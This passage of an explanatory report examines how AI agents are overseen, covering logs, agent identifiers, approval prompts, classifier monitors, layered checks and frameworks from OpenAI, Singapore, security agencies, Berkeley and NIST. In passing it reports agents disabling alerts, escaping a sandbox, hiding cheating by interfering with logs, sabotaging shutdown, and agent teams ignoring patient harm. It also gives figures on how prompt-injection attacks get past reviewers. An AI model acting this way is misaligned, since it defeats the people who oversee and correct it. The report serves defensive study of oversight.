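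The agent must not be able to change its own log or switch off the alerts. OpenAI describes an agent that was told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and disabled the security alerts because it thought the instruction covered monitoring notifications. The agent may have meant no harm, but the disabled alerts would have been just as useful to an attacker.

### How outsiders could trace an agent

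When Hugging Face announced the July break-in, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, which would show a service that a request came from an AI agent, and which one. They compare identifiers to watermarks, which show that an image or text came from an AI system, but an identifier would also cover tool calls. If the shop's bank stored the identifier with each payment, a customer could quote it in a complaint and the shop could find the matching entry in its log.

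An identifier doesn't prove that the agent had permission. Shi and DiFranzo cite a 2025 proposal by South and colleagues for "authenticated delegation", in which a person gives an agent authority with a defined scope, which the person can revoke and others can audit. With both an identifier and authenticated delegation, a bank could check that a request came from the shop's agent and that the finance manager had authorised it to make such payments.

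Neither would have done much to identify the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They used leaked credentials, so their requests could pass as those of the real owners, and an agent that would steal a password could also leave out its identifier. A service could refuse unlabelled agents, but it would first have to distinguish them from people. Identifiers are more useful when an agent on a legitimate task goes too far. If the agent on the Medicare portal had carried an identifier with a contact address, Australian officials who noticed its activity could have reached OpenAI without waiting to hear from the company.

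### Does a better record make anyone answerable?

An agent is useful because its user can stop watching each step, but someone still has to check what it does. Shi and DiFranzo argue that the less the user watches, the more accountability depends on the software and procedures around the agent, which they call the reduced-supervision paradox. If these only record what happened, the user has to find any mistakes afterwards, perhaps when it is too late to fix them.

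They divide an action's path into seven stages. In the case of the agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, *permission* is what its user allowed, presumably booking a place. The *action* is the removal, and the *trace* is the record of it. A *checkpoint* would have stopped the agent before it changed another person's booking. *Validation* is a separate check, such as whether the booking belongs to the user. *Recovery* means restoring the stranger's place in time for the class. *Contestation* means the stranger can challenge the removal and have someone review it. A complete log covers only the trace, and the stranger may never see that log.

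Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public sources on agents, 46 of them research papers, and recorded how clearly each one described these functions.

| Stage | Clearly described | Partly described |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | 17 | 38 |
| Action | 40 | 15 |
| Trace | 37 | 23 |
| Checkpoint | 6 | 40 |
| Validation by an independent checker | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 |
| Contestation | 1 | 28 |

Much of the contrast depends on the strict standard for a clear description. If partial descriptions count, traces appear in 60 sources, checkpoints in 46 and recovery in 40. A paper about how well an agent uses a browser also has little reason to explain a company's complaints procedure. Shi and DiFranzo chose the sources for their detail, and one person did the main coding. They acknowledge that companies may have unpublished controls. The counts show what outsiders can learn from these sources, but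 they can't establish how many working agents lack a way to undo mistakes.

The argument about timing is more convincing than the counts. A monitor that can pause an agent before a payment protects the shop from mistakes that even a perfect record would show only afterwards. But an organisation needs the record to repair any mistake, and the duplicate refund would be very hard to find without one.

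### Whose data the logs hold

A refund log may contain a customer's name, address, purchases and complaint, which might mention an illness that delayed the return. A log of a workplace agent may show what an employee did all day. Shi and DiFranzo warn that such records can reach developers and auditors who don't need them, and they cite research by Chappidi and colleagues in which record-keeping meant for accountability raised concerns about surveillance at work. Only nine of their 63 sources dealt clearly with privacy. Permanent agent identifiers add another risk, because services could use them to link a person's shopping, travel and medical appointments.

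Shi and DiFranzo recommend collecting only the data a stated purpose requires, limiting who can read it and deleting it after a set time. A single action number could link different views of the same event. The shop's engineer would see the error messages, its auditor would see the approval and the policy, and the customer would see only the refund and whom to contact. The deletion date is hard to choose because a person may take months to discover a mistake. One solution is for the shop to keep records for a short period by default and keep the relevant ones longer when someone complains.

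Privacy also limits what a developer can monitor for its customers. OpenAI runs a version of its monitoring system on external tool use by models it rates as critical cybersecurity risks. Unlike with internal use, it doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to its own staff. Where the system can intervene, it pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI honours agreements not to retain some customers' data, so the monitor can have less context. A shop that uses such a model therefore needs someone to receive the alerts, and that person will probably have to read its customers' data to judge them.

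## Do human approval and several layers of oversight work?

Someone has to judge each alert or request for consent, and how well they do it depends on when they become involved. At the shop, the finance manager could approve every payment the agent proposes, or only those that reach a checkpoint, such as payments over £2,000. Alternatively, an employee could watch the agent work and interrupt it, or an accountant could review the payments at the end of the month. Approving every payment offers the most chances to stop a mistake but takes the most work. The monthly review takes the least work but can only find mistakes after the money has been paid.

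### Approving every action

The best measurements come from coding agents. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code doesn't show whether people read the prompts, so Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

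The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can explain that decline, but more than four in five testers approved the command even near the start. Some may not have understood it, and others may have trusted the agent, which would be automation bias. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, so people working on their own projects may be more careful.

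Data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default.

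By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from a command line had written a rule that let some commands run without an approval prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

### Watching, interrupting and reviewing afterwards

People who stop approving each step may still supervise. In its February study, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although the experienced users approved more actions automatically. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. But people interrupted most often to provide missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures show that people were paying attention, but not how much harm they prevented.

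An agent can also stop on its own to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Asking helps when the agent is unsure what the user wants, but it doesn't catch mistakes the agent is confident about.

A person can interrupt an agent only if they can keep up with it. METR's president, Chris Painter, discussed the July attack on Hugging Face before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Krishnan reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026) that Painter warned that agents often do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

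The numbers from the July test support the warning. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents and that those on the message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 29 working weeks to read them all.

Reviewing the record later removes the time pressure, but there is still too much to read. The news site Semafor reports that the three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A million tokens of English is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading, so the investigators could not have read all the transcripts in full.

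The record may also be misleading or hard to understand. Painter testified that the agents spent days trying to hide their cheating, including by interfering with logs. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told the same hearing that researchers had already found reasoning in one OpenAI model that people could not fully understand.

### When another model does the approving

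Since August, Claude Code has by default sent risky actions to a classifier instead of a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. The software lets the agent read files and edit the user's project without a check. For most other actions, the classifier, a second Claude model, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then decides whether the user authorised the action. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands the decision to a person.

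The classifier works in two stages. The first decides quickly and errs towards blocking. The second reasons at length about whatever the first has flagged, and can overrule it. In a test on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also cleared some actions that the first had rightly stopped. In 52 real cases Anthropic had collected of an agent trying to do more than its user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6% and the two together missed 17%.

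In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to a command that overwrites the project's history. The shop's agent could make the same mistake if it treated a customer's general complaint about an order as a request to cancel it.

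A second test measured how much an automatic reviewer adds to the agent's own resistance to prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. With full access and no reviewer, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With OpenAI's automatic reviewer, 5.83% succeeded, so the reviewer stopped roughly seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. No attacks succeeded against Claude models with Anthropic's classifier, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test is a weak measure of what that classifier adds.

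Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that a classifier is better than constant prompts but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice is consistent with its poor results for human approval if people examine a rare, serious change more carefully than the fiftieth routine command of the day.

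### How much each extra layer adds

Training, tool limits, monitoring and human review tend to miss different problems, so a deployer can hope that one will catch what another lets through. An inflated invoice from a genuine supplier would pass the shop's automatic checks, but the finance manager might remember the agreed price. A monitor that reads bank records could find a duplicate payment that looked correct to everyone who approved it. A well-trained model may decline a harmful request even if nobody wrote a rule against it.

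Suppose three checks each miss 10% of harmful actions, and an action takes effect only if all three miss it. If their failures are independent, the share that gets through is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that half of each check's misses are the same actions for all three. Those actions are 5% of the total, and every one of them gets through. Among the remaining 95%, each check misses 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%, and here the failures are independent. The total is

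0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%.

Of 10,000 harmful actions, about 501 now get through instead of 10. A fourth check with the same blind spot would stop only one of those 501, while a check that caught half of the shared misses would stop about 250. The shop would therefore gain more from adding a different kind of check than from duplicating one it already has.

Anthropic's experiment with the paid testers allows a rough test of whether human and automatic checks miss the same commands. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers refused only 6 of those (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that the classifier blocked (15%). If their failures had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve would have reduced the share of dangerous commands getting through from 11.0% with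 the classifier alone to 10.4%. Adding the testers would have helped so little mainly because they refused few dangerous commands of any kind, but the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to spot.

Checks often fail in the same way, as Shi and DiFranzo warned, because they use the same model or the same incomplete record. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and all tool results from the classifier, so the agent can't argue for its action and instructions planted in a web page never reach the classifier. When Anthropic included this material, the classifier did worse on cases where agents had exceeded their instructions. Without it, however, the classifier sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up.

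Removing that material doesn't help if the agent and its checker are copies of one model that has learned a mistaken assumption. Attackers can also make the checks fail together by trying until something passes all of them.

Extra layers can also block harmless actions. If three checks each wrongly stop 5% of harmless actions, independently, together they stop 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If one check can overrule another, as Anthropic's second stage can, there are fewer false alarms but more harmful actions get through.

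### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A layer of oversight can weaken the others if each relies on another to catch the problem. In the GAP experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 requested live passwords after reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. Psychologists who study why bystanders fail to help in emergencies call this pattern diffusion of responsibility.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in teams of AI agents. They compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work and eight coders each wrote one part. All nine ran on the same model. The researchers tested five Claude models, typically with about 30 runs for each arrangement.

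In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. This was impossible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The agents had to decide how many cases to miss to save money.

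With Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's, which is about 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A deployer who had tested only single agents, or only one kind of task, could not have predicted these results.

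To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. On the sepsis task, teams of Mythos Preview agents were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data or discover that it endangered patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents explained the problem away or treated it as another agent's job.

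Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Controlling for whether anyone had tested the software, found the harm and tried to fix it reduced the gap to about 4 points. This is good evidence that diffusion of responsibility caused much of the gap, though the link was weaker for the news task.

A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 but was unreliable overall. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help either, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The reviewers used the same model as the coders, so the experiment doesn't show whether a different model would have reviewed better.

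Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, worked better. On the sepsis task, it was effective for three models but uneven for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. The most reliable arrangement was a safety lead plus a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing the work. With both, teams returned to roughly the level of a single agent on the sepsis task. On the news task, they came within a few points of a single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind. The document seems to have worked by making the coders more cautious, since they didn't test the software more often.

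The teams were not simply careless, because deployers usually want an agent to stay within its assigned task, and Anthropic's classifier exists to stop agents that go further. The safety lead resolves this conflict by making the wider check part of one agent's task. The same applies to layers of human oversight. If the shop's engineer assumes the finance manager reads each payment, and the manager assumes the software has already checked it, the shop needs someone whose job is to test the whole process.

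### What makes an approval meaningful

Singapore's framework for agents recommends approval checkpoints, and the EU's AI Act provides for human oversight of high-risk systems. Either can become a formality if the person approving has too many requests, too little information, no time or no real power to refuse.

The number of approval requests is the easiest factor to change. Cursor, a company that makes another coding agent, uses a classifier to review actions that its fixed rules don't settle. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and the agent can often find another way, so only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user. Suppose the shop's agent makes 400 payments a month and eight of them exceed the £2,000 limit. Reviewing those eight for ten minutes each would take the finance manager 80 minutes. Reviewing all 400 that way would take about 67 hours, so the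 manager would probably approve most of them unread.

The person also needs to understand what will happen if they agree. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run a command. The difference suggests that users read the plans, though it doesn't prove that they notice more dangers, because they may reject a plan when they prefer another approach. A plan describes a whole piece of work before it begins, while a command may make sense only to someone who remembers the previous twenty. For the carpenter's payment, the manager should see the amount, the matching order, the account and the shop's deadline for cancelling, all taken from the shop's records.

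How much time a person has to decide depends on what happens when they don't answer. If the payment is held until the manager answers, there is time to phone the carpenter, but if it goes ahead after five minutes, a busy manager has in effect approved it by not answering. Holding the action is a poor default only where delay does harm, as it might when an agent is containing a cyberattack.

Approvers must be able to refuse in practice as well as on paper. A manager who is blamed for every late delivery but gets no credit for preventing fraud has good reason to keep approving. The refusal also has to bind the agent, which might otherwise look for another way, as OpenAI's agent did when the Medicare website rejected its requests.

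The shop can measure whether its approvals work by copying Anthropic's experiment. Over a year, it could add 20 false invoices to the manager's queue, use software to block their payment, and count how many the manager refuses. A manager who did no better than the paid testers would refuse about three.

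## What do the frameworks written for AI agents ask for?

Companies, governments and universities have published advice on combining controls like these. The main documents all recommend that a deployer limit an agent's access, record what it does and have a person approve its riskiest actions. They differ on whether an agent should do risky work at all. None is legally binding, and there is little evidence so far that any has reduced harm.

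### An early list with open questions

OpenAI published one of the first lists in 2023. Shavit and colleagues recommended seven practices:

1. Check that the agent suits the task.
2. Restrict what it can do, and require approval for important actions.
3. Give it cautious default behaviour, such as asking when it is unsure what the user wants.
4. Let the user see its actions and reasoning.
5. Have a second AI system monitor it.
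6. Make it possible to trace the agent to a responsible person.
7. Make sure someone can always switch it off.

Switching an agent off can be difficult because it may be halfway through a task. Suppose an agent is arranging a meeting of five people and has invited two of them when its user stops it. Shavit and colleagues suggest preparing a fallback, such as a script that tells those two that the meeting may not happen. The user should also be able to stop any helper agents that the first agent has started.

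They expected agents to find ways around fixed limits. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to do something itself could email a person and persuade them to do it. They also warned that existing sandboxes might not contain highly capable agents.

The paper leaves open questions about each practice, including how much testing is enough and how to keep people from approving actions without reviewing them. It says that even together the practices would not be sufficient, and it leaves out protection against attackers who hijack an agent, which takes up much of the later guidance. It expresses the hope that society will agree on a baseline, so that after an accident people can tell which party fell short of it.

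### What an agent can do and what it can decide

Singapore's government has gone further towards such a baseline. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released a framework in January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four parts. Deployers should assess and limit the risks before they start, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and give users what they need to act responsibly.

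To limit the risks, IMDA distinguishes between an agent's action-space and its autonomy, as does the World Economic Forum's 2025 report *AI Agents in Action*. Action-space is the range of things an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is its freedom to decide how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. A refund agent that follows a fixed script but can pay out any amount has little autonomy and a large action-space. An agent that can choose how to investigate complaints but can only read records has more autonomy and a smaller action-space. A deployer can make either agent safer by reducing whichever of the two is larger.

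IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the deployer should block the tool instead of telling the agent to avoid it. Where a firm limit isn't possible, IMDA recommends more monitoring or human review. The preference for enforced limits fits the AIRGuard test, in which writing the policy into the prompt helped only modestly.

Each agent should also have its own identity in a central register, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. As a rule of thumb, an agent should never have more authority than the person it acts for.

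IMDA suggests approval checkpoints for four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments
- unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions the user wants to approve, such as purchases above a certain price.

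A request for approval should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, the deployer can require the approver to write down a reason. If nobody is available to approve an action, the software should refuse it.

IMDA also recommends auditing the approvers by measuring how quickly they answer and how often they reject or change what the agent proposes. A low rejection rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, so these measures would work best alongside a test like the shop's false invoices.

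### When several agents work together

Version 1.5 added a discussion of risks that arise when agents interact. A company may lose track of how many agents it has. Two agents may interpret the same task differently, or have conflicting goals, as when a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue-protection agent blocks the refunds. Pricing agents at competing companies might settle on higher prices without anyone telling them to. IMDA acknowledges that researchers are still studying how far these are new kinds of risk.

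It recommends testing agents together as well as separately, limiting the memory they share, and having them exchange structured messages instead of free text. Structured messages should help against planted instructions, like those that reached the messaging agent in the job-applicant example. They wouldn't fix the problem in the sepsis teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, where no agent checked the finished work.

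### How one company sorted its work by risk

The framework includes case studies from companies that use or sell agents. In one of the most specific, Dayos, which sells workflow automation, replaced its own IT help-desk system with an agent. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

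About 60% of requests, including password resets, access requests and status questions, fell into the lowest tier. The agent handles these without an engineer, and the employee who made the request confirms the result. A reviewer checks a sample of them "biweekly". Another 30% were problems such as a failed connection between two systems. The agent finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which included changes to live software, security settings and permissions.

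Out of 1,000 requests, engineers would therefore approve 300 fixes and handle 100 requests themselves. This division of labour is clear, and another company could copy the three questions in an afternoon.

The weak point is Dayos's scoring, which treats password resets as low in severity and fully reversible. An attacker who impersonates an employee could request a reset, confirm that it worked and read the employee's files before anyone noticed. The company could reset the password again, but the attacker would still know what was in the files. Requests for access carry the same risk. A deployer that copies the method should ask whether it can undo an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

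Dayos says it retired the old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study doesn't report how many requests the agent got wrong.

### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The six cyber security agencies are more cautious. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, which might include dropping a low-value process.

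The agencies group the dangers into five categories. One is privilege risk, which comes from giving an agent too much access. In their example, a procurement agent has access to a company's finance system, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the changes.

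Design and configuration risks include permissions that the software checks only at start-up, as with the customer-support agent described earlier. Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent whose goal is to keep a system running might turn off security updates because they require a restart. Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, which let one failure spread. Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a mistake, such as a wrong payment, and the logs are too fragmented to show which step caused it.

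One incident can belong to several categories. In another of the agencies' examples, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent can write to the whole file system, so it does both and destroys the evidence. Least privilege would have prevented this, and so would the agencies' recommendation to hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

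The guidance lists more than 100 recommended practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, without ranking them. Several are stricter than Singapore's. An agent should prove its identity again before every privileged call, and the system should reject any agent not in a trusted register. The designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

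The agencies recommend requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and a person to approve as well when the stakes are high. Agreement may add little if the agents all use the same model. Srinivasan and colleagues found that review by copies of the same model didn't reliably help.

An organisation that gave agents only low-risk work would have little use for rules about high-stakes actions. The agencies may have included these rules because many organisations already give agents riskier work. The agencies note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They also recommend *beginning* with low-risk tasks and increasing access gradually. A reader could take the restriction to low-risk work as a firm rule for now or as advice on where to start.

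They are cautious because they consider current methods of testing agents so immature that it is nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Until testing improves, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency.

### Checkpoints and off switches in the Berkeley profile

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published its Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile in February 2026. Madkour, Newman and four others wrote the profile, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). It extends the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

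*Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), a critical post on Stanford Law School's website, describes the profile's main controls. Deployers should rate an agent's autonomy from L0 to L5 and give it only the access it needs. A person should review the agent's work when it has run unsupervised for too long, made too many calls to other software or requested something outside its scope. An agent that crosses certain thresholds should be shut down automatically, with manual shutdown as a last resort. The profile also calls for safeguards against agents that resist shutdown, and cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100.

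The post calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for agents, but argues that its checkpoints come too late, because the agent may already have made the important decisions by the time a threshold triggers a review. This is a fair criticism of limits on time or number of calls, since a checkpoint after 50 calls won't stop a harmful third call. The criticism is less convincing for checkpoints triggered by requests outside the agent's scope, because software can hold such a request before it takes effect.

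A harness carries out an agent's tool calls one at a time or in batches, and it can hold any of them. The post also claims that agents don't work in separate steps where a checkpoint could fit, but the control it prefers, human approval before a sensitive action, depends on the harness being able to hold a call.

The criticism of shutdown is stronger, because stopping an agent doesn't stop the helper agents it has started. The post instead recommends cancelling changes, isolating the agent and controlling messages between agents. These all come from the author's own catalogue of 48 controls, and the post reports no tests of that catalogue, so the evidence for the alternative is no better.

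### Standards still in preparation

NIST started work on standards for agents at about the same time. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* presents the project as a way to help people adopt agents with confidence and to help agents from different companies work together. The project's three aims are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The announcement also mentions securing American dominance in the technology. The initiative is a programme for producing standards, so a deployer can't yet follow it as it might follow Singapore's framework.

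Work on identity has made the most public progress. NIST asked for comments on a concept paper by 2 April. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued for a strong identity system, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out design principles on 27 October.

In October, NIST and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, working with the National Security Agency, also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) reports that they cover highly capable agents during training and evaluation, especially unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. The same conditions existed at OpenAI in July.

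The agencies wrote these practices mainly for organisations that train and test agents, rather than for companies in Hugging Face's position, which have to deal with somebody else's agent. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed.

### The frameworks side by side

The table covers what each document asks for directly. The NIST column refers to the standards initiative, not to the October practices on incidents.

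| | OpenAI's practices | Singapore's framework | Six agencies' guidance | Berkeley profile | NIST's initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Readable reasoning; clarifying questions | Filters for harmful content; notice that the user is dealing with an agent | Filters for planted instructions; checks on output | Treats misinformation spreading between agents as a risk | Not one of its aims |
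| Tools | Limits on actions | Least privilege; software limits preferred to prompts | Least privilege; fresh checks before privileged calls | Least privilege; autonomy levels | Research on security and identity |
| Monitoring | A second AI system | Logs, alerts and audits | Several independent monitors | Thresholds for time and number of calls | Not one of its aims |
| Human approval | For important actions | Four kinds of checkpoint | For high-impact actions | When an agent crosses a threshold or leaves its scope | Not one of its aims |
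| Accountability | A way to trace each agent to a person | Named duties for teams and suppliers | Named owners for risks and errors | Ways to keep agents from escaping oversight | Agent identity |
| Audience | Developers, deployers, users | Deployers | Developers, vendors, operators | Organisations managing risks from agents | Industry and standards bodies |
| Binding? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Can anyone check compliance? | Hardly; it leaves open how much testing is enough | Partly; it suggests measures but no pass mark | Partly; many controls are specific, but no outside body checks them | Partly; time and calls are measurable | Not before there is a standard |

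Text gets the least attention, as one would expect from documents about agents. The larger gap, shown in the last row, is that none of the documents gives an outside body the job of checking whether human oversight is "meaningful". An auditor could easily check whether an agent is in a register or whether its permissions expire, but judging oversight is much harder.

### A hospital scheduling agent under two frameworks

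Suppose a hospital wants an agent to manage outpatient appointments. The agent would read referral letters and patient records, book, move and cancel appointments, and text patients.

On a strict reading of the six agencies' guidance, the hospital shouldn't use it, because patient records are sensitive and a delayed appointment can do serious harm. The hospital could still have an agent book meeting rooms, or list free clinic slots without seeing any patient's name.

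Singapore's framework would allow the full agent if the hospital could limit the risks to a level it would accept. IMDA says a meeting is easy to reschedule but warns that a wrong medical appointment may affect a patient's health, so the hospital would have to consider what each appointment is for. Using Dayos's method, it might let the agent move a routine eye test by a few days at the patient's request. A clerk would approve any cancellation or any delay of more than a week, and only a doctor could change how urgent a referral is.

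Some of IMDA's checkpoints would need interpretation. IMDA lists sending communications among irreversible actions, so a literal reading would require a person to approve every text message. At a minute each, approving 300 messages would take five hours a day. IMDA accepts that constant human oversight is impractical at scale. The hospital could approve the standard wording once and let the agent fill in only the date and the clinic.

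Suppose the agent misreads a referral for suspected cancer as routine and proposes moving the appointment from Tuesday to six weeks later. The software holds the change because the delay is longer than a week. The patient keeps Tuesday's appointment if the clerk reads the referral, but may wait six weeks if the clerk approves the change without checking it. Correcting the calendar afterwards won't recover the lost time.

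Under the strict reading of the agencies' guidance, the agent never sees the referral, and a clerk handles the whole task. The clerk could make the same mistake. To know which arrangement is safer, the hospital would have to compare the error rates of clerks working with and without the agent, and neither document gives those rates.

Even if the hospital instead treated low-risk work as a starting point and later expanded the agent's role, the two documents would still differ. IMDA accepts permissions that last for a fixed time or a session. Suppose a clerk lets the agent act for them until 4 p.m., then moves to another department at 10 a.m. The agent could keep its access to the old department's patients for six more hours unless someone revoked it. The six agencies want the system to check authorisation at every request, so the agent would lose that access at its first request after the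 hospital updated the clerk's role.

Singapore's framework asks the hospital to tell patients that they are dealing with an agent, explain what it can do and how it uses their data, and give them a person to contact if something goes wrong. The agencies' guidance concentrates on protecting the hospital's systems and has no comparable list. A patient whose appointment had disappeared would probably find a person to contact more useful than the cryptographic check.

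### Have the frameworks changed what anyone does?

OpenAI's experience shows the limits of voluntary practices, since a company can publish good advice and not follow it everywhere. In 2023 its researchers recommended automatic monitoring and strong network controls, and expressed doubts about sandboxes. In July 2026 the company was running cyber security tests without the monitors that read its models' reasoning, and its agents escaped from their sandbox.

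The best evidence of adoption comes from Singapore's case studies, but the companies and agencies involved supplied them and had little reason to submit failures. Some of the work also predates the framework. GovTech, the government's technology agency, started introducing coding agents in October 2025, three months before IMDA published version 1.0. It began with its own staff and low-risk systems, and didn't at first let the agents connect to outside tools. This shows that a gradual introduction is practical, but it doesn't show that the framework caused it.

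The results in the case studies are mostly savings of time and money. Cyber Sierra, for example, reports that its agent cut the work on security questionnaires at a financial institution from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. None of the case studies compares harm before and after an organisation adopted the framework.

The testing that IMDA recommends has found faults. Google and three Singapore agencies tested an agent that filled in applications for social assistance, before it handled any applications from the public. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application didn't need. The testers read its reasoning, which sometimes included the assumption that it had to use all the information available to it.

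Another criticism is that the frameworks are too general to use for comparing one agent with another. IMDA leaves each organisation to decide how much remaining risk is tolerable, so two hospitals could both follow its advice and set very different limits. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) says that banks, suppliers and regulators have no shared way to describe or test how reliable an agent is, so customers and boards have to rely on what the bank says about itself. According to the paper, US banking regulators made the problem worse by leaving agents out of their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk.

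Frameworks have to be somewhat general, because a £2,000 limit makes sense for a shop's payments agent but not for an agent that books appointments. But a framework could let each deployer set its own limits and still require all deployers to report the same things, such as the share of test mistakes that approvers caught.

Voluntary guidance can also become hard to ignore. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* predicts that NIST's documents may become standards in practice even without legal force. It overstates their effect by saying that the launch already made the risks of agents a matter of regulatory compliance, because NIST had only asked for comments. A buyer can make guidance binding on a supplier by putting it in a contract. IMDA suggests that contracts with suppliers cover security arrangements, performance guarantees and data protection. If the hospital's contract required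 a fresh permission check for every request, the supplier would have to provide one, even if the guidance behind that requirement was voluntary.

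## Does existing law already cover what agents do?

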